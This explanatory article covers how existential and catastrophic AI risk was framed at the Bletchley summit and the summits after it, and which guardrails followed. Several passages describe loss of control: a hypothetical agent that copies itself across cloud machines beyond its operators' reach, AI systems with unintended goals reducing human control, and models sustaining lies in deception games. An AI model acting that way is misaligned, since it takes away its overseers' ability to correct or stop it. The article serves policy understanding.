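# Existential risk at the early AI safety summits and the guardrails that followed

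## The summits, and what "existential risk" and "guardrails" mean

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to handle artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration from the fourth summit, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Indian government, 2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

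Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley warning, 26 also appear on the New Delhi list, as does the EU; only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. The texts may differ because these governments came to think the danger smaller, because the hosts changed the subject, or because a text that 89 parties can accept has less in it. Telling these explanations apart requires defining some terms, because officials, philosophers and legislators use the same few words for quite different things.

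### Four meetings

The UK government planned to limit attendance at the first summit, at Bletchley, to around 100 people, according to its scope paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). India admitted 300,000 people to the New Delhi summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers from the Washington think tank who went there. These figures measure different things, since Bletchley was a closed conference and New Delhi, in the Brookings account, was closer to a trade show.

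| Place | Date | Host | Official name | Rough size | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | About 100 participants | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders from 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 and the EU | Seoul Declaration, plus a ministerial statement |
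| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | Participants from over 100 countries | Summit statement, without the US and the UK |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | About 300,000 people | New Delhi declaration (about 90 endorsers) |

The Seoul figures come from the texts the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Counts for New Delhi differ slightly, with 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund listed in the posted declaration but a total of 91 in New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, names the United Arab Emirates as the partner for 2028.

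### How bad, and by what route

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as a risk of premature human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. (Bostrom writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life", to include whatever humans might become.) The second half of the definition covers catastrophes that large numbers of people might survive but from which they could never recover, such as a collapse without end or a world order that nobody could reform. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction.

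A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale that humanity could survive. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to show how much the difference between catastrophic and existential risk matters. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second would also prevent every later generation from existing. The distinction can be useful even to people who reject Parfit's ranking, because survivors of a disaster can learn from it.

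Legislators define these terms differently. In the U.S. Code, under a 2022 law on emergency preparedness, "existential risk" covers only extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" means events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced models, a risk is "catastrophic" if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Parfit's 99% war would kill about eight billion people. "Catastrophic" can therefore describe events that differ in scale by a factor of more than a hundred million. This is probably one reason governments so readily sign statements that use the word, since a minister who fears extinction and one who fears a bad cyberattack can both agree to it.

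"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome is. The British scope paper for Bletchley sorted dangers by their cause and focused on misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Experts still disagree about where loss of control begins. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review initiated by the Bletchley governments, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must operate outside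 anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several definitions, finds no common one, and attributes much of the difference to whether the loss has to be lasting. Researchers also describe a slower version, called passive loss of control, in which no machine resists anyone but people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

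Three cases help to keep the terms apart.

Present harms are those that AI already causes, including discrimination, fraud, surveillance and harm to workers. For example, a company might rank job applicants with software that learned from its past hiring and marks women down. Nobody intended the bias, and the company could switch the software off tomorrow. Courts and regulators have familiar tools for helping the victims. But the software could treat a million applicants unfairly and probably still not count as catastrophic under the Californian definition, which counts deaths, injuries and damage.

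Suppose a small group with little training uses a chatbot to get through the difficult steps of making and releasing a pathogen. This is misuse, because the chatbot works exactly as its users wish and they use it to do harm. The result might be a few deaths or a pandemic. It could therefore be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if nobody survived or the survivors could never rebuild. The natural remedies are for the developer to test the model before release and build in refusals that are hard to get around.

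In the last case, an AI agent with access to a company's cloud computing accounts copies itself to other machines, and its operators cannot stop it. This is loss of control, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for severe loss of control: the system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A customer service chatbot with no access to computing infrastructure lacks that opportunity. If engineers shut the agent down after a week of heavy financial losses, the episode would meet the European definition of loss of control but arguably not the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. It would become an existential catastrophe only if nobody ever regained control and the system's actions were ruinous. A person can take loss of control seriously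 and still think extinction very unlikely, a position often overlooked in the dispute over Bletchley.

The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), these were mainly the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was too specialised to count. Critics disliked the definition because the models it covers change as AI improves. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* records that an industry group launched by four AI companies that July defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the best existing ones. Read literally, this covers no model that anyone has yet released. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body,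 complained that the term kept existing models out of regulation. The British wording was "match or exceed", which at least included the leading models of the time. California later chose a fixed threshold, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives as 10^26 computing operations in training. That is easier to check, though danger does not necessarily begin at that number.

### In what sense the risks are "abstract"

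People who worry about extreme AI risks and people who think the worry is overblown both call these risks abstract or speculative, but the two groups mean different things by those words.

When people worried about existential risk call it speculative, they are describing the evidence. Bostrom concedes that most existential risk this century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios", to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control scenarios "hypothesised" and the risk "unusually ambiguous" in likelihood, nature and timing. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause such scenarios. Neither Bostrom nor Bengio's group dismisses the danger. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell whether it holds a hungry lion.

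When critics call existential risk "abstract", they are objecting to the priority it gets. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, broadly supported the Bletchley summit, but in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* he reported complaints of a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". These critics argue that ministers have limited time, and that people whom AI has already wronged have a better claim to it than people in a hypothetical scenario. The cave analogy does not answer this objection, because a traveller can easily walk round a cave, while a government that devotes its one summit to existential risk cannot use it to address other problems.

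Time has not settled the matter. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, told Transformer for *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That counts against anyone who forecast disaster by 2025, but much less against the view that danger arrives with capabilities that models did not yet have. The evidence also varies between the extreme risks. It is already fairly concrete for misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers use AI in real cyber operations, and that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The evidence for loss of control was mostly laboratory experiments and argument. The summit agenda bundled the two risks together, although "abstract" describes loss of control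 better than misuse.

### Framing, and four grades of guardrail

That bundling is an example of framing, the choice of which part of a problem to treat as central. Framing shapes who is invited and which remedies are considered. British officials accepted in their scope paper that AI could spread misinformation, discriminate and displace workers, but argued that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with these harms. Given that choice, it made sense to keep the guest list short and weighted towards people who already worked on frontier models, and to consider remedies such as model testing. A summit on hiring software would have needed trade unions and equality lawyers. Even with this framing, the guests disagreed. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes three rival analyses of the problem among them,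 and a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between those analyses.

A guardrail is a commitment, institution or rule meant to keep AI development or use from causing severe harm. The word was in official use before Bletchley. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, an online forum post, reproduces the British government's account of a 2023 meeting between Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of AI companies; "the right guardrails" and "existential threats" both occur in it, a few lines apart. Guardrails come in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

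1. Shared statement. Governments agree on a form of words. The Bletchley signatories "resolve" and "encourage", and nothing happens to a country that later does neither.
2. Public institution. A government sets up a body with staff and a budget. The main example is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its current name.
3. Company commitment. A developer promises particular conduct, usually in a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A good framework contains risk thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
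4. Binding law. The state imposes duties and can enforce them. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 53 as the first such law on frontier AI in the United States. Since January 2026 it has required the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

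The order reflects how tightly each grade binds the company that builds the model, not how much good it does. An institute with skilled staff and early access to models may well prevent more harm than a vague company pledge, but if the institute finds something alarming, the company still decides how to respond unless a law provides otherwise.

The grades also differ in who can undo them. A government can drop a shared statement by declining to sign the next one, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. An institution depends on the government that funds it. The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although Brookings notes that it still convenes the international network of institutes. A company can rewrite its own framework. Undoing a law takes a legislature or a court, so laws are durable, but they are also hard to pass. California's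 governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 the following year.

People disagree about how the Bletchley summit's focus on extreme risks affected guardrails. One view, close to Transformer's, is that the focus was necessary groundwork, because it brought a small group of governments and companies to concrete commitments that a broader meeting would not have produced. The other, which *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) put forward in the month of the summit, is that it was a distraction that hindered serious work on the harms AI was already causing or about to cause. Both could be partly right, since rules against weapons misuse may have come at the expense of rules against biased hiring.

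## How warnings of extinction reached the British government in 2023

Until 2023, British politicians who studied AI worried mainly about biased software, data protection and the power of large technology companies. One example is *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords select committee's report on AI's "economic, ethical and social implications". According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, committee members discussed superintelligent machines but judged AI's real risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The committee also proposed that Britain host a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI. It was another five years before a government chose extreme risk as the subject for a summit.

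The British government had occasionally raised extreme risks from AI before 2023. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and a section near the end of the 2021 National AI Strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers. Neither had much effect on regulation. In 2022 ministers were still asking regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

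OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak took office, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Britain regulated uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, which left no obvious regulator for a chatbot that drafts contracts, discusses symptoms and writes code. The UK government acknowledged this problem in its white paper of March 2023, but thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose models on which products like ChatGPT run. It raised the possibility of a reporting duty for models above a certain size but did not propose one. Its worked examples were firms like the fictional Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. The government mentioned existential risk in a box about risk monitoring, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team should watch.

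### From the pause letter to a summit

Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. They also wanted dedicated AI regulators, strict certification and rules on liability.

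No government ordered a pause, but according to Ritchie and colleagues, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a parliamentary debate and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, called the white paper's approach "toothless exhortation". He also complained that nobody regulated the development of AI, an objection that applies whether or not one believes AI could cause extinction.

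Ministers were still thinking mostly about growth. In April they announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described the taskforce's purpose as helping Britain "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* noted that this was the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged such a threat. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on a press report from 2024, add that the executives discussed how severe the risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.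 The joint statement records only that the UK was "well placed to lead the international discussion", so the evidence that the companies suggested a summit is second-hand.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely, and the three executives who had met Sunak. The statement came too late to have prompted that meeting, but it gave ministers something to cite. Unlike the pause letter, it proposed no remedy, so a company head could sign it without promising to stop anything, and a government that disliked regulation could quote it without promising to legislate.

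The government announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited the "dozens of leading experts" who had warned that AI might endanger humanity, and mentioned the meeting with the three companies. It also included endorsements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

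Hogarth became chair of the taskforce on 18 June, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He was a striking choice for a body that ministers had set up to promote adoption, since he had signed the pause letter and written an essay against the race to build artificial general intelligence. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would now be a "key focus" before the summit, and AI companies had committed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth also agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe.

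The change of direction became official in September, when the taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. It explained the change by citing "potentially significant frontier risks", and gave the example of a model that becomes good enough at biology to make biological attacks easier. Its new advisory board combined AI researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, with national security figures. In a written statement to the UK Parliament that month, ministers still described the original £100 million as money to help the UK "adopt" safe AI. The taskforce later became the world's first AI safety institute.

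### Turning a warning into a scope

A sentence about extinction offers little to plan a two-day meeting around, and the UK government's scope paper for the summit did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Officials arrived at misuse and loss of control by asking which harms were most likely to arise from frontier AI, or from a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. This test does not rank harms by severity. Misinformation, bias and job losses fail it because much weaker systems can cause them too.

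Internationally, officials left those other harms to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body) and the G7's Hiroshima process. This division of labour is partly reasonable, but it excluded some of the summit's participants. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine summit countries that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Their governments could discuss extreme risk at the summit but had no seat in most of the forums dealing with the other harms. At home, Britain's process for dealing with bias was the March white paper, whose principles had no statutory force.

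The scope paper set the summit five objectives:

- a shared understanding of frontier risks
- a process for international collaboration
- safety measures for individual organisations to take
- joint research, including on how to test models
- a showcase of AI's benefits

None of these commits anybody to new law, although the second does refer to supporting "national and international frameworks".

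The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper for delegates, covered a wider range of risks, with sections on misuse, loss of control, and societal harms such as bias and disruption to jobs. On biological weapons, it said that existing models could give some help with laboratory work, but that studies had not yet shown whether they added anything to an ordinary web search.

The paper gave an economic explanation of how humans could passively lose control of AI. Competition pushes everyone to use AI systems that are cheaper or better than human judgement, and as the economy comes to depend on these systems, taking the decisions back becomes more and more expensive. An AI system might also actively reduce human control, either because a malicious user told it to or because it had goals its developers did not intend. The paper described early signs of the capabilities needed to do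 this, such as models that could keep up a lie in simple deception games, but considered them too weak to pose a significant risk. It called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The officials behind the paper had not accepted the extinction warning uncritically. Its reviewers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher who takes extreme risk seriously, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype. The government also stated that the paper was not official policy. The paper even described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny future generations its benefits, oddly ranking this above a pandemic.

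The discussion paper makes firmer claims about economics. It compares AI developers to polluters, because society bears much of the harm from an unsafe model while the developer bears the cost of making it safe. It adds that a developer that adopts strict standards when others don't may lose ground to competitors. These are standard arguments for regulation, but the paper recommends only more research.

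### "Not to rush to regulate"

In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported on 19 October, ahead of the summit, that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He made the case to the public on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The government published the discussion paper the same day, along with a study of future scenarios and a report on security risks that drew on intelligence assessments.

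In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed the dangers in rough order of likelihood. AI might help people build chemical or biological weapons, and criminals might use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity might lose control of AI completely. Sunak then read out the extinction statement but immediately played down the risk, saying that it was not something to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of AI's biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

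But Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". He favoured innovation as a point of principle, and he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Britain would instead build the capacity to test models inside government, because companies should not be "marking their own homework". It would also propose an international panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

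Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), called Sunak's second reason "overly bleak", because researchers had already done much to explain how AI works and to map its social and ethical risks. Mittelstadt is surely right about hiring software. Sunak had a better case for frontier models, since the government's discussion paper described safety testing as ad hoc and without established standards. But a government that cannot yet write a detailed safety standard can still pass a simpler law, such as one requiring companies to tell it what they are training and to hand over models for testing. President Biden's executive order, issued within days of the speech, required American developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests. In Britain, access for testers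 remained voluntary. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public of risks that "could end our way of life" but declined to act quickly.

Between March and October, then, the government's account of the danger changed a great deal and its position on legislation hardly at all.

### Why Britain chose extreme risk

Sincere alarm is the simplest explanation, and decent evidence supports it. The Government Office for Science (2023) began consulting experts on frontier AI in April, before the Downing Street meeting, and eventually drew on more than 50. The government spent real money on testing. Sunak also took a political risk, as Matthew Gill argued for the Institute for Government (2023), though Gill agreed that governments should attend to unlikely but very damaging events. Covid had recently shown why they should, and ministers modelled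 the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's vaccines. However, the intelligence-based report was about generative AI making attackers more capable, up to 2025, which supports alarm about misuse. On loss of control, ministers were relying on the opinions of experts who disagreed with one another.

Ministers wanted to host a summit partly out of alarm and partly, as they openly said, because Britain needed a role. In the June announcement they said that leaving the EU let the country act "more quickly and agilely", and pointed to the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked on that trip to Washington why anyone would listen to a "mid-sized" country, Sunak pushed back, according to Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI*. Days later he was presenting Britain as a possible home for a global AI regulator, as Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI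 regulation* (2023) reported. Britain had no AI regulator of its own at the time. It also had neither America's influence over AI companies nor the EU's power to set rules for a huge market, but it could bring people together. Olivia O'Sullivan, writing for the think tank Chatham House, urged the UK government to seize this "problem-solving role".

The search for a role also helps to explain the narrow scope. Other forums had already taken up AI ethics, the subject the Lords had in mind in 2018. Michelle Donelan, the UK government's technology secretary, said that global discussions had included no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Critics published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch replied that plenty of well-funded research organisations, many of them connected to technology companies, already worked on that. Both claims can be right, since the critics were not describing global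 discussions.

That reply leads to the third explanation, lobbying. Some of the influence is a matter of public record. Sunak cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act, and their chief executives had discussed existential threats with the prime minister two weeks before the summit announcement. People worried about extreme risk also had a hand in the vocabulary. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and other researchers proposed regulating "frontier" models whose dangerous capabilities could be "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". By September, as UKTN (2023) reported, the taskforce was defining frontier models as ones with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". (Anderljung is also one of the three authors of *From Turing to Tomorrow*, so that history is partly an insider's account.)

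Byline Times (2023), a British news outlet, traced connections between the taskforce and effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading existential risk. Its main example was Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. By 2023 his research centre was one of the government's partners for the summit. These ties are real, and the department should have answered Byline's questions about them. They do not show that the advice was bad or that anyone gave it for money, and in 2023 it would have been hard to find people without such connections who could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Other groups used ordinary channels, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, which responded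 to the public consultation on the white paper with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023).

In 2025 Sunak sought clearance for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs. The application is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, though critics can now add it to their case.

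A better test is to compare what each group wanted with what it got. The signatories of the pause letter wanted a pause, certification and liability rules, and got none of them. Campaigners on extreme risk may have captured the government's agenda, but not its policy. The companies did better. They got a summit, a government testing team whose access they controlled, and no new law. Some critics think they also benefited from the talk of extinction. But successive British governments had been promising light regulation of AI since well before the Downing Street meeting, so Sunak would have been reluctant to legislate even without lobbying by AI companies.

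## What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people came, 50% more than officials had planned for, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The UK government's final guest list had 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies and 7 multilateral organisations. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the two public warnings earlier that year, as well as groups that work mainly on present harms, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. No trade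 union was on the list. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met separately at the British Library.

Under the UK government's programme, delegates split into eight roundtables on the first day. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met other ministers.

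### What the roundtables concluded

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of the eight discussions. The summaries are short lists of unattributed points, so they show roughly what each group would accept but not who argued for what.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Her group judged existing AI systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, usually failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the outside world. The group expected future models to improve in all three respects.

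The group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But it also found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat. CSIS quoted only the reassuring part, as a sign that delegates had calmed down after a year of warnings. The part it left out matters more for policy, because a government that cannot rule out a disaster may have reason to act before it has proof.

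Teo's group also suggested that governments might restrict frontier development more tightly, or potentially even pause "some aspects" of it, while safety research caught up. The central demand of the pause letter, issued seven months earlier, had now appeared in a British government document, though in a very hedged form. The group added that any such measure would depend on governments being able to stop bad actors from getting round it. It also wanted society to decide which decisions people should never hand to an AI system, which is a remedy for passive loss of control. The Chair's Summary, published the next day, lists eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits, but does not include a pause among them.

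The roundtable on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, was more definite. It concluded that GPT-4 and similar models already made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. This went further than the British government's discussion paper of the previous week. According to CSIS, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were still studying what models could add to an ordinary web search.

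Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the table on society, which described the societal risks from known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Teo's group found that current models posed no existential risk. The two findings are compatible, since Teo's group was talking about the survival of humanity and Schaake's about the survival of institutions and rights, but a word with such different meanings would be of little use in a treaty.

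The roundtable on developers, chaired by Donelan, concluded that company safety policies were only a baseline and did not "replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Six days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had told the Royal Society that Britain would not rush to regulate.

A companion paper with the same title, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), covers the ministers' roundtables on the second day. The ministers discussed skills, public services, the UN's development goals, and above all deepfakes and disinformation, because many countries had elections coming. The paper does not mention loss of control.

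### The dispute over China

Inviting China was probably Sunak's most contested decision about the summit. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation, writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, HuffPost UK reported in *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak replied in the Royal Society speech that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

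China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. Wu shared the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China two weeks earlier. Henshall (2023) reports in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that every nation had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about nations' rights as a reference to the chip restrictions.

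At the summit, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, which warned that nobody can withdraw an open model after release, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The group also saw benefits in openness, but its emphasis was nearly the opposite of Wu's.

China's role on the second day was less clear. It was not on Britain's list of "like-minded" participants and did not appear in the group photograph, yet Beijing said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. Two meetings probably ran in parallel, with Wu attending Donelan's rather than Sunak's.

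In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had predicted that it would never agree to anything. "Both were wrong," he said. The second group was certainly wrong, because China signed the declaration. But Truss had predicted that China would not keep its word, and signing could not test that prediction because the declaration contained hardly anything a country could break.

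The invitation was still worth making. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out to Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation while on bad terms. Drexel was less hopeful, and said that American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems. Even if Drexel is right, the invitation did Britain little harm, because the governments discussed model testing on the second day without China.

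### Reading the declaration

In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which covers everything from a chatbot that ignores instructions to the end of human rule. The words "existential" and "extinction" and the phrase "loss of control" do not appear in the declaration.

Frontier AI first comes up in the fourth paragraph of the UK government's published text. The first two paragraphs are about the benefits of AI, its uses in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In the third, the signatories list ten matters that need attention, including human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy. "Safety" is sixth on the list, between regulation and human oversight. The governments call all of these issues "critically important".

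The warning comes near the end of the fourth paragraph: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". "Deliberate or unintentional" roughly matches the British division between misuse and loss of control. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the evidence for misuse was strongest, and they also mentioned disinformation. Sunak had got the word "catastrophic" that he wanted, but "serious, even catastrophic" also suited a government that expected serious harm and doubted it would be catastrophic.

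The governments then say it is "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of what to do about them. For policy, they recommend a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, echoing the British government's slogan for light regulation, "pro-innovation". They note twice that policies may vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". On frontier risks, they promise to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

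In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argued that the text stretched "safety" well beyond protection from death and injury to include human rights, the development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this meant that governments had quietly recognised the existential risk framing as too narrow, but suggested that they might instead have been looking for a politically neutral idea that different factions could support.

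The second suggestion seems more likely. The UK government's scope paper, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), had already defined AI safety broadly, as preventing many kinds of harm, including psychological and economic ones, while giving the summit a narrower focus. Countries such as Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil had obvious reasons to want development in the text, and adding a paragraph on it was an easy way for Britain to get their signatures.

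### The American emphasis

While the roundtables met on the first day, Kamala Harris, the US vice president, gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, but that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

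Harris never mentioned loss of control. Both of her examples of threats to humanity were cases of misuse, and a weapon that endangers "the lives of millions", as she put it, would be catastrophic but not existential by Bostrom's definition. Her argument works better as a claim about priorities than as a definition. A person whose life AI has already ruined gains nothing from hearing that worse could happen to everyone. But if "existential" covers anything that ruins one life, officials need another word for risks that would end all human life.

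She also differed from Sunak on regulation. She called voluntary company commitments "an initial step" and said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before the public. She asked Congress to pass legislation adding to the reporting duties in President Biden's new executive order.

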